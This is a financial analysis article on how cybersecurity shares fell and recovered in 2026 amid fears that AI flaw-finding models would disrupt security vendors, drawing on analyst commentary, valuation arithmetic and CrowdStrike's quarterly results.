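By the end of April, investors had sold off security shares three times, and most reports gave fear of AI disruption as a reason. That phrase covers at least four arguments. AI companies might sell flaw detection themselves and take the vendors' customers. Software with fewer flaws might need less protection. Cheap AI might force vendors to lower their prices. And attackers using AI might defeat existing products so often that customers stop trusting them.

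Few people made these arguments under their own names, and articles generally attribute the fears to "investors" or "the market". The replies came from named people, many of whom ran security companies or managed funds that held the shares, and so stood to gain from higher share prices. Others were brokers' analysts, who seldom advise clients to sell. In April, 42 of 56 analysts rated CrowdStrike a buy or strong buy, according to AllMind's *This cybersecurity stock has room to run following Claude Mythos Preview's release*.

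### AI companies as competitors

On 20 February, Barchart described a fear that AI was turning from a "copilot" into a direct substitute for specialised security software. The argument is that many companies already pay an AI lab for a coding assistant, and if the lab adds security scanning to the same subscription, they may not renew their contracts with separate scanning companies.

*Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, by the research firm Forrester, made the most detailed case for this. It compares Anthropic's launch with earlier moves by the big cloud companies. Amazon Web Services introduced its own threat-detection service, and Microsoft added endpoint security to licences that large customers were already buying. A bundled tool only has to be good enough for a finance chief to question paying for a separate product.

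Forrester thought Anthropic mainly wanted customers to trust the code that Claude writes, rather than to take over application security. This motive still threatens scanning vendors, because a lab that has it can include a scanner without needing to profit from it. Forrester also expected the labs to automate sorting security alarms and detecting attacks next. This would be a much bigger threat to CrowdStrike than code scanning.

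The investment bank Berenberg replied the day after the leak by distinguishing application security from what it called runtime security, the protection of machines and networks in use. It estimated that application security makes up about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market, according to Sharecast News. A tool that reads code before release does not do the job of a Palo Alto firewall, which protects the place where the code runs. Berenberg accepted that the news was "not positive" for Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 but called the wider sell-off harsh.

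If AI labs took over all of application security, the industry would lose roughly 1.2% of its market. The Global X fund lost about twice that on 27 March, even after subtracting the stock market's fall. So investors either were worried about more than code scanning or sold without making Berenberg's distinction.

Berenberg underestimated the model when it expected "incremental advances". Eleven days later, Anthropic reported thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. But the distinction between scanning code and watching for intruders still holds, because even a perfect code scanner does not monitor a company's laptops.

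Analysts at the investment bank Stephens said the "cyber capabilities" in the draft referred to possible misuse in attacks, not to a replacement for security products, Kumaresan reported. One of them, Todd Weller, said the market was "misinterpreting the news" and called the fall a buying opportunity, according to Maliarenko and Saifutdinova. Stephens was right about the published passages, and its argument is a good reply to investors who sold because they expected a rival product from Anthropic, but not to those who sold because they expected better attackers.

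SecureWorld's *Did AI Just Kill Cybersecurity?* (2026) quotes a February LinkedIn post by George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, about asking Claude to build a tool to replace CrowdStrike. Claude declined, and Kurtz presented the refusal as an answer to investors' fears. The refusal is very weak evidence, since a chatbot's response to one request doesn't show what an AI lab's engineers could build in two years.

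Kurtz also made a better argument, writing that "an AI capability that scans code does not replace the Falcon platform", CrowdStrike's set of products. SecureWorld also reported a reason from analysts at the bank UBS, who said that endpoint, identity and network products depend on private data and on systems that respond immediately, and that a chat model has neither. CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won’t ‘Reshape Cybersecurity’* similarly argued that a model trained on public data will never have the customer data and threat intelligence that vendors have collected over years.

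A rich competitor can buy a company that has such data, so "never" is too strong. Google, for example, bought the security companies Mandiant and Wiz. Building a rival to CrowdStrike would still be a far larger project than adding a scanner to a coding assistant.

CRN also asked why CrowdStrike and Palo Alto would have joined Project Glasswing if the model threatened their existence. They might have joined because of that threat, since staying out would have left the model to their competitors. Forrester's *The 10 Consequences Nobody’s Writing About Yet* calls Anthropic "the most important partner for every security company" and warns vendors about depending on a company they have no influence over.

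Earlier bundling has had mixed effects. CrowdStrike's annual recurring revenue grew 24% in the year to January 2026 despite competition from Microsoft's bundled endpoint product. But a bundle can still ruin a weaker company or one with a single product, so the bundling argument is most convincing for the specialist code scanners.

### Software with fewer flaws

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, argued in 2025 that AI could make breaches uncommon by repairing flawed code. "I believe it will lead to the end of cybersecurity," she said, according to SC Media. She blamed most breaches on badly made software rather than on brilliant attackers. If the software improves, companies will have less reason to pay for products that make up for its faults.

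Easterly returned to the argument after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. In *The Aftermarket She Diagnosed is the Aftermarket She Prescribed*, Paranj quotes her describing a huge industry built to defend against flaws "that should never have existed in the first place". The abstract of *The End of Cybersecurity*, a University of Oxford talk on the same theme, points out that programmers have been patching the same types of flaws since the first internet crash in 1988.

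Easterly was writing about public policy and called better software a long-term goal. Her forecast also depended on people building and governing the AI tools securely. Shareholders who sold in an afternoon were making a simpler assumption, which Rapid7, a vulnerability management company, described as "better code scanning equals reduced need" for detection, response and the management of known weaknesses.

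David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, disputed the first step of this argument. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*. He said companies already leave many known flaws unfixed, so finding more changes little. He noted that, according to Anthropic, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

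Lindner's 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic had found the flaws within a few weeks and the software's makers had had little time to repair them. He also overstated his case, since the flaw in OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years, which shows that finding flaws can be hard. But he was right about the backlog of known flaws, because a flaw that a company leaves unrepaired is no less dangerous when an AI model found it.

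Others have explained why fixing vulnerabilities is slow. Forrester's *Project Glasswing Shows That AI Will Break The Vulnerability Management Playbook* says that many organisations lack an accurate list of the software they run. Some old systems need repairs from people who understand their decades-old designs, and AI tools that repair code on their own were still at an early stage. Privette (2026) pointed out in November, in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?*, that even after someone writes a fix, a large company has to approve it, install it and check that it worked.

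In February, Forrester expected the greatest gains in new code that AI both writes and maintains. Even if a bank wrote only flawless programs from now on, it would still be running its old ones and software bought from other companies.

AI may also create more software to protect. *Disrupted or Discounted?* (Gannatti and Kuramshina, 2026) argues that AI speeds up programming and so enlarges the "attack surface", all the places where an attacker could try to get in. If AI halved the number of flaws per line but a company wrote three times as much code, the company would have 50% more flaws. Gannatti and Kuramshina work for WisdomTree, which sells a cybersecurity fund, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

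Many intruders do not need a software flaw. Lindner gave the example of an attacker who pretends to be an employee's boss or a member of the IT staff. Someone with a stolen password can still get into a perfectly written payroll program. By CrowdStrike's own count, 82% of detections involved no malicious program, which also suggests that repairing code would leave much of the company's work in place.

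### Lower prices

Digital Today's report on the share falls of 27 March listed pricing power among the things that investors thought AI companies might take from security vendors. A vendor can lose money even if it keeps every customer, because those customers may pay less. In April, Barchart (2026) described a belief that AI would offer protection "at a significantly lower cost".

Suppose a vendor charges a customer $300,000 a year for a scanner that costs $240,000 a year to provide. The customer says its AI subscription now includes a scanner and asks for 20% off. If the vendor agrees, it keeps the customer but loses its entire $60,000 profit.

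Valens Research's *Cybersecurity’s “moat” is starting to show cracks* (2026) is one of the few analyses to make this argument directly. The investment research firm wrote that security vendors had prospered in a market limited by human ability. It argued that if a model finds flaws faster than people or older tools can, companies that sell detection, testing, code review or flaw-finding will struggle to justify premium prices, and the profit will go to whoever controls the best model. Valens saw Anthropic's $100 million in credits as a way to get customers used to Anthropic's product. Valens expected today's largest vendors to do best because they already have the customers.

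Penetration testing is the clearest example. Companies hire testers to break into their systems and report how they did it, typically for $20,000 to $120,000, according to *The 10 Consequences*. Forrester thought testers could charge that much because few people could find the flaws. Once a model can find them, a tester has to charge for explaining which ones matter and how to repair them. Forrester warned that the business model of a vendor whose value comes "from finding and not fixing" won't last.

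But Forrester also gave a reason prices might not fall quickly. In its piece on vulnerability management, it estimated that a company running such a model itself would pay at least as much as before in usage fees. Outside testers who used the model would pass the fees on to the company. The high fees for Claude Mythos Preview gave vendors some protection, which would disappear if equally capable models became cheap.

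David Brumley of Bugcrowd, a company that organises freelancers to find security flaws, told SecureWorld that AI "compresses certain features" of security products while increasing the total amount of security work. He compared the industry to radiology, where people predicted around 2016 that AI would replace radiologists, yet US training programmes are now at record levels. The comparison is a fair warning against forecasts of sudden collapse, but trainee numbers don't show what a scan costs. UBS expected some pressure on code scanning and on certain tools that analyse security records.

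Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush replied that AI-assisted attacks were pushing security budgets up, and SecureWorld reported that some vendors were raising sales targets by as much as 30%. Higher spending could make up for lower prices across the industry, but it would not help a company whose main product had become a free extra in another company's subscription.

### Attackers who outpace the products

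Anthropic's leaked draft predicted a wave of models able to exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Fortune (2026). VPNCentral, citing Barron's, reported a fear that stronger AI could overwhelm existing defences unless vendors adapted quickly.

Wallstreetcn explained how AI might hurt security vendors' profits. AI helps attackers write deceptive emails, improve their attack programs and find flaws, so they can attack on a larger scale. Vendors then have to spend more on research and computing to provide the same protection. If customers' budgets are limited, vendors cannot pass on the whole cost. Salas said that signature-based products, which recognise attacks from known patterns, could become obsolete.

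Zach Lewis, who runs information security at a university in St. Louis, told Quiroz-Gutierrez he worried that attackers with no programming background could use an AI agent to exploit systems. He advised patching known flaws and strictly limiting what each employee can open. Customers already buy vulnerability management and identity products to help them do both.

More attacks would normally increase demand for security, so this argument gives a reason to sell the shares only if vendors' costs rise faster than their sales or customers decide that the products have failed. Maliarenko and Saifutdinova reported that a portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments, whose funds held CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Fortinet, asked why the best security companies wouldn't be the ones to fight such a threat.

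Many of the replies argued that AI would increase the need for security products. Stephens called AI a "cyber threat accelerant" that would make them more important, and Kurtz wrote that AI "doesn’t eliminate the need for security. It increases it." Joseph Gallo of the investment bank Jefferies expected security companies to be a "net beneficiary" of AI because attacks were growing in number and sophistication, according to Dow Jones' *4 Reasons Cybersecurity Stocks Are Primed for a Breakout* (2026). The bank KeyBanc upgraded CrowdStrike in April because it expected Claude Mythos to speed up security spending.

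The broker XTB cited a 2026 World Economic Forum report for the claim that AI increases companies' demand for security services. According to Forum figures given by Gannatti and Kuramshina, nearly nine in ten organisations saw AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk, and 64% checked the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% in 2025. These figures show that organisations were worried and doing more checks, but not which products they would buy.

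XTB's other reply was to ask why, if Anthropic's tools were so powerful, the public learned of them through a data leak. It suggested that Anthropic could not use its own tools effectively, that the tools were weaker than claimed, or that the leak was deliberate. Anthropic said someone had set up a publishing system wrongly, which is a more ordinary explanation and fits the known facts. The mistake is weak evidence of how well the model finds flaws in code.

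Some evidence suggested that attacks can help a security company's shares. JFrog, which had suffered the worst loss on 20 February, gained 17% in March (Bloomberg, 7 April, republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Analysts said that month that attacks on software suppliers had shown the value of its security products. But JFrog sells tools for checking software components, so its gain doesn't show how customers would treat a vendor whose product had let an attacker in.

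Lindner's point about slow repairs weakens the case for the vendors, because if companies take months to install patches, a faster attacker has months to use each flaw. Forrester warned in April that attackers could study new patches and build working attacks from them at scale, which would make a customary 30-day wait before patching unacceptable. In the short term, it advised companies to block attacks on unpatched flaws with firewall rules, automate detection and response, and isolate vulnerable machines. Palo Alto and CrowdStrike sell products for this work, so slow patching could bring them more business, as long as the products keep working.

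Hardly anyone could judge in April whether AI would hurt security vendors. Kudelski Security, a security services company, complained of speculation about "a tool none of us has been able to evaluate". The partners who had the model were cautious in public. CrowdStrike's technology chief, Elia Zaitsev, said the model showed what defenders could now do at scale and that attackers would inevitably try to exploit the same abilities, according to CRN.

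### Opposite forecasts about attacks

Successful attacks should become less common if AI removes most flaws from software, and more common if attackers outpace existing products. Either forecast could be a reason to sell the same stock, and VPNCentral thought investors had read the leak both ways at once. Kudelski Security noticed the same split among security professionals after the April announcement, with some expecting "the end of cybersecurity" and others "a vulnerability apocalypse".

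Both forecasts can be right if they apply to different periods. The investment research firm Citrini Research expects security companies to boom in the near term, while AI is uncovering existing flaws and adding new software faster than it removes threats. The firm also sees a risk that AI will turn security products into cheap, interchangeable goods. The forecasts could also apply to different customers. A software company that repairs its code every day might become much safer while a hospital with twenty-year-old machines becomes less safe.

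An investor who gives each outcome a small probability, and thinks both are bad for CrowdStrike, has two reasons to pay less for its shares. But that investor can't count every later piece of news as confirmation. A rise in successful attacks would be evidence against the idea that better code was already reducing the need for protection. It would fit the fear that AI would make attackers faster, but it would hurt the vendors only if customers blamed the products instead of buying more of them.

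The popular reply that AI increases the need for security is similarly limited, because it addresses only the fear that demand will disappear. People who fear that the products will stop working already agree that the need for security will grow.

### Which products each argument threatens

The table compares the four arguments with what each group of products does.

| Product group | AI labs take customers | Fewer flaws, less demand | Lower prices | Attackers outpace products |
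|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application security | strong | weak | strong | weak |
| Vulnerability management | moderate | moderate, over many years | strong | moderate |
| Endpoint security | weak for now | moderate | weak | strong |
| Firewalls and secure access | weak | moderate | weak | strong |
| Identity | weak | weak | weak | moderate |

A lab's code scanner competes directly with application security tools. Forrester thought the launch of such a scanner in February had done real damage to three kinds of tool: those that check a company's own code against fixed rules, those that look for flawed components from outside, and those that collect the findings of other scanners. It is less of a problem for these vendors if attackers get past defences, because they do not claim that their tools stop attacks in progress.

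**Vulnerability management** is the only group to which all four arguments apply at least moderately. Forrester predicted that Claude Mythos would "break the vulnerability management playbook", but this was mainly about how companies work, with public flaw lists, monthly patches and long queues of repairs. CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Suggests Vulnerability Management Will Soon 'Break'* names Erik Nost as one of the analysts behind the prediction.

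They did expect AI-based tools to replace scanners that match installed programs against the public CVE catalogue, partly because Anthropic's partners might record new flaws in their own closed system. *The 10 Consequences* adds that a surge in discoveries could leave the people who maintain the public records months behind, so scanners would rank flaws using incomplete data.

Yet Forrester also wrote that security is now limited by the ability to "absorb, prioritize, and act on" problems. Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 sell help with prioritising, and a customer with ten times as many known flaws needs more of it. Their prospects depend on whether they can move from listing flaws to getting them repaired before a cheaper tool does. Rapid7 conceded that displacement was "real" where flaws follow well-understood patterns, as they often do in application security.

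Endpoint security products from CrowdStrike and SentinelOne can catch an intruder who uses an unknown flaw, but perhaps not one who moves very fast. CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report, cited by SecureWorld, put the average time between an attacker's first break-in and their move to another machine at 29 minutes. If AI shortens that to seconds, a product that relies on a person to read its alerts will be too slow. Better code would prevent some break-ins, but not those that use stolen passwords.

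Firewalls and secure access products can shield a flawed server until someone repairs it, which is useful when flaws appear faster than patches. But these products also run software, and a model that finds flaws in operating systems may find them there too. Customers would then have good reason to blame the vendor. Bloomberg reported on 7 April that hackers had already used AI tools to breach more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries.

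**Identity.** AI that writes convincing messages in a boss's name could make identity checks harder to get right, but also more necessary. The four arguments give investors the least reason to sell shares in identity vendors, although Okta and SailPoint shares had some of the largest falls on 20 February.

### Why investors sold anyway, and what a fall implies

Evercore, an investment bank, focused more on when investors would return. After meeting investors in Europe, it reported that they were still subdued and worried about large language models eroding software companies' advantages, according to AllMind's summary, *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model release pressures cybersecurity stocks, Evercore comments*. Investors who look for cheap shares were staying away because they saw nothing that would soon push prices up. Evercore expected the shares to swing around each new AI model and to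 reach their lowest point slowly and unevenly.

Adam Tindle of Raymond James told Bloomberg that the story of AI disrupting security was "fundamentally wrong", but he thought herd behaviour might still make some shareholders give up. AllMind's *Raymond James says security stocks may face pressure despite strong fundamentals* reported that his firm wanted tangible evidence of disruption before accepting the pessimists' case. Ryan Isherwood of Significance Capital Management, which held Palo Alto shares, told Bloomberg that it would take a few years to know whether AI had reduced the companies' growth, "and in the meantime the risk is impossible to disprove".

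A small doubt about the distant future can move a share price a good deal. The simplest valuation formula assumes that a company's cash flow grows at the same rate forever:

value = cash flow ÷ (r − g)

Cash flow is next year's figure, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is the growth rate. If r is 10% and g is 5%, the company is worth 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = 20 times next year's cash flow. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4.5%, it is worth 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.045) ≈ 18.2 times. Its value falls by about 9%, even though next year's cash flow is unchanged.

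The effect is larger for expensive shares. CrowdStrike traded at 78 times expected earnings in early April and Palo Alto at 42 times, according to Bloomberg. If earnings stand in for cash flow and r stays at 10%, a multiple of 78 implies growth of about 8.7% a year. Cutting that growth rate by half a percentage point would lower CrowdStrike's value by 28%, and the same cut would lower Palo Alto's by about 17%. No company can grow at 8.7% forever, so these figures are only a rough guide to how sensitive the shares are to growth expectations.

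A fall can also reflect a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose investors decide there is a 14% chance that AI will halve a company's value and an 86% chance that it will make no difference:

0.14 × (−50%) + 0.86 × 0% = −7%

A 7% fall is then reasonable, even though every investor thinks the company will probably be fine. By the same calculation, CrowdStrike's abnormal return of −3.6% on 27 March corresponds to a 7% chance of losing half its value. The two abnormal returns of −8.7% in February compound to a loss of nearly 17%, which corresponds to a one-in-three chance, a large risk to infer from a limited preview of a code scanner.

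The calculation should also include the possible benefits. If the same investors saw a 35% chance that a wave of AI attacks would raise the company's value by 20%, the expected gain of 7% would cancel the expected loss, and the share price should not move.

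## May to November 2026: the shares recover and company results come in

### The May rally

Security shares rose in May as quickly as they had fallen in the spring. By 21 May, the Global X fund, launched in 2019, had gained 26.14% since the end of April, and the Amplify fund, launched in 2014, had gained 17.27%. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026), neither fund had ever had a better month.

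Twelve of the companies in the Global X fund had gained more than 20%:

| Company | Main business | Gain in May, to the 21st |
|---|---|---|
| Fortinet | firewalls | 54.19% |
| CrowdStrike | endpoint security | 45.85% |
| Akamai | web delivery and protection | 39.40% |
| Palo Alto Networks | firewalls | 37.55% |
| Zscaler | secure access | 33.49% |
| SailPoint | identity | 31.17% |
| Gen Digital | consumer security | 29.60% |
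| SentinelOne | endpoint security | 26.91% |
| Rubrik | data backup and recovery | 25.78% |
| Rapid7 | vulnerability management | 23.90% |
| Tenable | vulnerability management | 22.07% |
| Okta | identity | 20.90% |

CrowdStrike had closed April at $445.75, so its gain put the share at about $650, two-thirds above its price before the leak.

Analysts, including those at Wolfe Research, now called Mythos a reason to buy security. According to Benzinga, the April fear was that AI was getting better at finding flaws, that finding flaws had protected the vendors from competition, and that they had therefore lost their protection. Benzinga considered the first two claims right and said the mistake was to assume that companies facing a new threat would spend less on defence. But the second claim was also wrong, at least for the companies at the top of the table, because Fortinet and CrowdStrike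 had never earned much from finding unknown flaws.

Benzinga also pointed to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a company's systems by themselves. Palo Alto's research found that machines and AI agents outnumbered human employees by about 82 to 1 inside large organisations, and each needs an identity and a set of permissions. But the identity vendors SailPoint and Okta were in the middle and at the bottom of the list, when identity vendors should have done best if that was why investors were buying.

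Fortinet, the best performer in the rally, had the clearest reason for its gain. On 7 May it reported quarterly revenue of $1.85 billion, against the $1.73 billion analysts had expected, and billings (the amount it invoiced customers) were up 31% from a year earlier. It raised its forecast for the year, citing demand from new AI data centres. BTIG upgraded the share within two days, and six other brokers and banks followed. But the results covered the first quarter, which ended a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the rise in Fortinet's firewall sales had little to do with the model.

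Tenable and Rapid7, the vulnerability management companies, rose a little less than the fund. Qualys is not among the twelve, so it either gained less than 20% or was not in the fund. Investors still seemed to prefer companies that block attacks to those that identify flaws, but Tenable's 22% gain in three weeks does not suggest that they expected its business to disappear.

### Zscaler loses its gains

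Zscaler fell by about 26% in late May, after the company gave a disappointing forecast. If its share had changed little since the 21st, the fall cancelled the whole of its May gain:

1.335 × 0.74 ≈ 0.99

Schaeffer's Investment Research reported that the news rattled other security shares too. In April, BTIG's downgrade had seemed too small a reason for Zscaler to fall 11.4% in a day. The May forecast makes the downgrade look better founded and gives reason to doubt that Mythos was the main cause of Zscaler's April losses.

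### Why CrowdStrike fell on 4 June

CrowdStrike published its results for February to April on Wednesday 3 June, after the market closed. Net new annual recurring revenue was $255.8 million, up 32% from a year earlier, and the company raised its full-year forecast. The chief executive, George Kurtz, called the quarter "the Mythos moment", but the shares fell the next day.

CrowdStrike closed at $747.61 on Wednesday, then fell about 9% in trading after the results, according to Parameter. By early afternoon on Thursday it was down 7%, a loss of about $13 billion in market value, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026). Palo Alto was down 3.3% and Netskope 16.3%.

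Asuncion (2026), in *CrowdStrike Stock Jumped 6% Into Its 4-for-1 Split*, reports that the shares fell 3.81% on 3 June in reaction to the results, but the results came out after trading had ended that day. The figure may be Thursday's closing move, which would mean that the shares regained nearly half of their loss in the afternoon, or it may be a fall on Wednesday unrelated to the results.

Nothing in the results was bad, but the stock had become very expensive after rising about 90% since the March results. Some analysts thought investors were taking profits. Others said buyers had hoped for even stronger forecasts, given that Kurtz was describing "a deluge of customer, prospect and partner inquiries". The company forecast net new ARR of $284 million to $286 million for the following quarter, growth of 28% to 29%, down from the 32% it had just reported.

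CrowdStrike was trading at 138 times its expected earnings for the next twelve months, twice Palo Alto's 69. In early April Bloomberg had put CrowdStrike's multiple at 78. CrowdStrike's two figures may rest on slightly different estimates, but they suggest that the spring rise came mostly from investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit rather than from higher profit forecasts.

At such a multiple, a very small disappointment can sharply lower the share price. In the simple valuation formula, with a required return of 10%, a multiple of 138 implies that cash flow grows by about 9.27% a year forever. Lowering that rate to 9.22% reduces the share's value by 7%. The formula is too crude to value a real company, but it shows how a company's shares can lose $13 billion in value after a good report.

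### The split

By Monday 29 June CrowdStrike's shares had recovered to $742.91, after gaining almost 6% in a day. That was above analysts' average price target of about $715. Bernstein, one of the more cautious brokers, had a target of $413. Asuncion also counted more than 1,000 sales by CrowdStrike insiders in six months and no purchases, though many of the sales followed plans that the sellers had set up in advance.

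Trading on the new basis began on 2 July, with four shares for each old one, so the price of $742.91 became $185.73. CrowdStrike reported adjusted earnings of $1.10 a share in June, before the split, and $0.31 in August, after it. The August figure is equivalent to $1.24 on the old basis, so earnings per share rose.

All CrowdStrike share prices from here on are on the new basis.

### Three sets of results

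The next table compares CrowdStrike's three results since the leak with the two before it. The fourth column gives the company's forecast from the previous quarter. The October 2026 forecast is estimated from its forecast for total ARR.

| Quarter ending | Net new ARR | Growth from a year earlier | Company's forecast | Total ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | $265 million | 73% | – | $4.92 billion |
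| 31 January 2026 | $331 million | 47% | – | $5.25 billion |
| 30 April 2026 | $255.8 million | 32% | about $250 million | $5.51 billion |
| 31 July 2026 | $332.8 million | 51% | $284–286 million | $5.84 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | $419.2 million | 58% | about $345 million | $6.26 billion |

CrowdStrike published the figures in the first row in December 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2025) and those for the July quarter on 26 August 2026 (CrowdStrike, 2026). The last row comes from the results of 23 November, as summarised in secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026).

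The fear in February and March that AI would take business from cybersecurity companies proved wrong for CrowdStrike over these seven months. If customers had been leaving for cheaper AI tools, or waiting to see what the AI companies would offer, net new ARR should have been the first figure to weaken. It was well above its year-earlier level in every quarter, by a growing margin. In August CrowdStrike also reported that it was keeping more of its existing customers' spending than before.

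It is hard to tell from the April quarter whether Mythos caused the growth, because Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, just over three weeks before the quarter ended. CrowdStrike beat its early-March forecast by only about $6 million, and growth was slower than in either of the two quarters before the leak. CrowdStrike was already growing fast before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of the model. However, the 73% growth in the October 2025 quarter looks high because it is measured against a weak quarter in 2024, when net new ARR was only about $153 million.

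The July and October quarters are better evidence. CrowdStrike made both forecasts after the announcement, when it already knew about the inquiries, and still beat them by about $47 million and $74 million. The company's forecast for growth in net new ARR over the full year rose in steps:

| Date of forecast | Expected growth in net new ARR, year to January 2027 |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 20% |
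| March 2026 | about 22.5% |
| June 2026 | 27.7% |
| August 2026 | 34% |
| November 2026 | about 45% |

CrowdStrike gave the first of these figures with its results for October 2025, two months before the year began. Net new ARR for the previous year was $1.01 billion, so the increase from 22.5% to 45% means that CrowdStrike now expected about $225 million more new business in the year than it had just before the leak. Mythos can't have added much more than this unless other business got worse, and it may have added much less, because companies usually choose forecasts they expect to beat. CrowdStrike had beaten analysts' earnings estimates for ten quarters in a row, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026).

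### What management said, and Falcon Flex

Kurtz tied the growth to Mythos twice. In June he said the model had shown that "AI needs a cybersecurity ecosystem", and in August that the Mythos moment had "translated into mass-market acceptance that AI adoption needs security". Neither results announcement included a dollar figure for Mythos's effect on growth. In June the finance chief, Burt Podbere, cited a record number of possible deals for the next quarter, customer retention, "Falcon Flex momentum" and "the AI technology wave".

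In November, after the strongest of the three quarters, Kurtz said growth had accelerated "as customers consolidated on the Falcon platform through Falcon Flex".

Falcon Flex is a CrowdStrike contract in which the customer commits to a total amount of spending and can then add products without negotiating each purchase. For example, a hospital that starts with endpoint protection can later add identity protection, drop its old identity supplier and pay CrowdStrike from the sum it has already committed. Asuncion reported that customers who come back for a larger Flex contract increase their spending by 51% on average, though these are the customers who wanted more.

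Flex was spreading long before the leak. CrowdStrike had more than 1,000 Flex customers by the summer of 2025. Flex customers accounted for $1.35 billion of ARR in October 2025, more than three times as much as a year earlier, and $2.29 billion by July 2026. Their ARR rose by about $940 million over those nine months, while the company's total ARR grew by $920 million.

Not all of the growth can be credited to Flex, because when an existing customer moves to a Flex contract, its whole ARR moves into the Flex total, including what it was already paying. The share of CrowdStrike's customers using six or more of its products hardly changed, from 50% in January to 51% in both April and July. If Flex was leading customers to buy more, either the effect was mostly among customers who already had many products, or new customers with few products offset it in the overall share.

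The Mythos and Flex explanations are compatible, since Mythos was a reason to spend more and Flex was a way to do it. Vellante (2026) argues in *CrowdStrike's post-Mythos surge* that the model turned AI security from a worry for later into an "immediate buying event", and that Flex was one of the main ways CrowdStrike turned the alarm into contracts. The timing fits, because board members were asking about Mythos in April and May, and large companies often need months to sign a contract. However, the timing would also fit almost anything else that raised demand in the summer.

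Some of the demand that executives credited to AI came from the spread of AI agents inside companies, not from fear of AI that finds flaws. CrowdStrike sells a product called AIDR (AI detection and response) that monitors how a customer's own AI tools behave. AIDR's ARR more than tripled in the April quarter, from a base the company did not disclose, and Kurtz thought it could become a bigger market than endpoint security. By November, Falcon Guardian, another CrowdStrike product for securing AI agents, had passed $100 million of ARR in its first year. If all of that was new, it made up about 7% of the growth in CrowdStrike's ARR since October 2025. Companies that buy these products are worried about what their own agents might do, and might have bought them even if Mythos had never existed.

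CrowdStrike was still making almost no profit under standard accounting rules. It earned $27.8 million in the April quarter, helped by a gain on investments, then $5.3 million and $24.9 million in the next two quarters. It made an operating loss in the April and July quarters, largely because it pays employees partly in shares.

### How much of the rise came from results

CrowdStrike closed at about $229 on Friday 20 November, compared with $98 before the leak. The company was worth $234.9 billion, up from about $99.6 billion. Its forecast for revenue in the year to January 2027 had risen far less, from about $5.9 billion to about $6.08 billion. The price-to-sales ratio on that year's revenue therefore went from

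99.6 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 17

to

234.9 ÷ 6.08 ≈ 39.

The comparison is a little unfair because that year had barely begun in March and was nearly over by November. If revenue grows by 28% in the next year, as it did in the October quarter, it will reach about $7.8 billion, which gives a ratio of 30. Either way, investors were paying roughly twice as much for a dollar of CrowdStrike's future sales as they had in March, so better results account for only a small part of the gain.

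The order of events supports this. By 3 June, the evening of the first results after the leak, the share price had reached the equivalent of $186.90. Two-thirds of the rise to November's price happened before CrowdStrike published sales for a full quarter after the announcement. Investors had marked the company down in the spring without any evidence that it was losing customers, and in May they marked it up by much more, again mostly without sales figures. The later results justified their optimism about growth, though not necessarily the price.

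In September, The Information's *CrowdStrike and Okta Trade at Big Premiums Despite Unproven AI Payoff* (2026) reported that the S&P Kensho cybersecurity index had risen 41% for the year, compared with 11% for the S&P 500. The headline's description of the payoff as unproven fits Okta and the rest of the sector better than CrowdStrike, whose growth had clearly picked up by then. But a payoff large enough to justify a valuation of 30 times next year's sales was still unproven.

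### Who recovered and who lagged

The table compares closing prices before the leak, after the second sell-off and just before the Zscaler deal. CrowdStrike's earlier prices are divided by four.

| Company | 26 March | 10 April | November | Change since March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | $98.16 | $94.76 | $229.44 (20 November) | +134% |
| Palo Alto Networks | $156.36 | $155.73 | $362.10 (19 November) | +132% |
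| Zscaler | about $141 (31 March) | about $122 (9 April) | $194.82 (20 November) | about +38% |

CrowdStrike's November price comes from the terms of the Zscaler deal, and Palo Alto's comes from 24/7 Wall St. Without the adjustment for the split, CrowdStrike would appear to have lost 42%. Zscaler's starting price is from after the leak, when the shares had already fallen, so its gain from before the leak is smaller than the table shows.

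Palo Alto did as well as CrowdStrike. Its revenue grew 34.5% from a year earlier, to $3.41 billion, in the quarter to July, though part of that growth came from CyberArk, an identity security company it had recently bought. Its shares rose another 6.5% on 19 November after news of its results and an acquisition.

Okta's shares lost 9.2% on 20 February, but by 5 November they were up 98% for the year, more than CrowdStrike's, even after falling 10% that day. Okta's loss now looks the least justified of the February losses, as one would expect, because the arguments about AI applied least to companies of its kind.

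Fortinet gained more in May than any other company in the Global X fund. SentinelOne, CrowdStrike's closest competitor in endpoint security, gained 27% in the same weeks, much less than CrowdStrike. SentinelOne's shares were trading at $21.29 in mid-October. Tenable and Rapid7 gained less than the fund in May, although both sell help with the backlog of flaws that Mythos was expected to create. Their gains show that investors' fears had eased, but investors put far more money into the big platforms.

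### September and October

On Monday 14 September security shares rose after calls to slow the development of AI. This may be because a slower pace would give the vendors longer before an AI lab could replace them, or because warnings about AI might frighten customers into buying protection. CrowdStrike rose a further 3% on Tuesday, while the Nasdaq fell and Palo Alto hardly moved. Moadel (2026), in *CrowdStrike Advances 3%*, attributed CrowdStrike's gain to the demands that AI agents would soon place on companies' networks, which is an argument for faster adoption of AI.

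Security shares reached record highs in early October. Then on Wednesday 14 October they fell over OpenAI's plans to sell security products.

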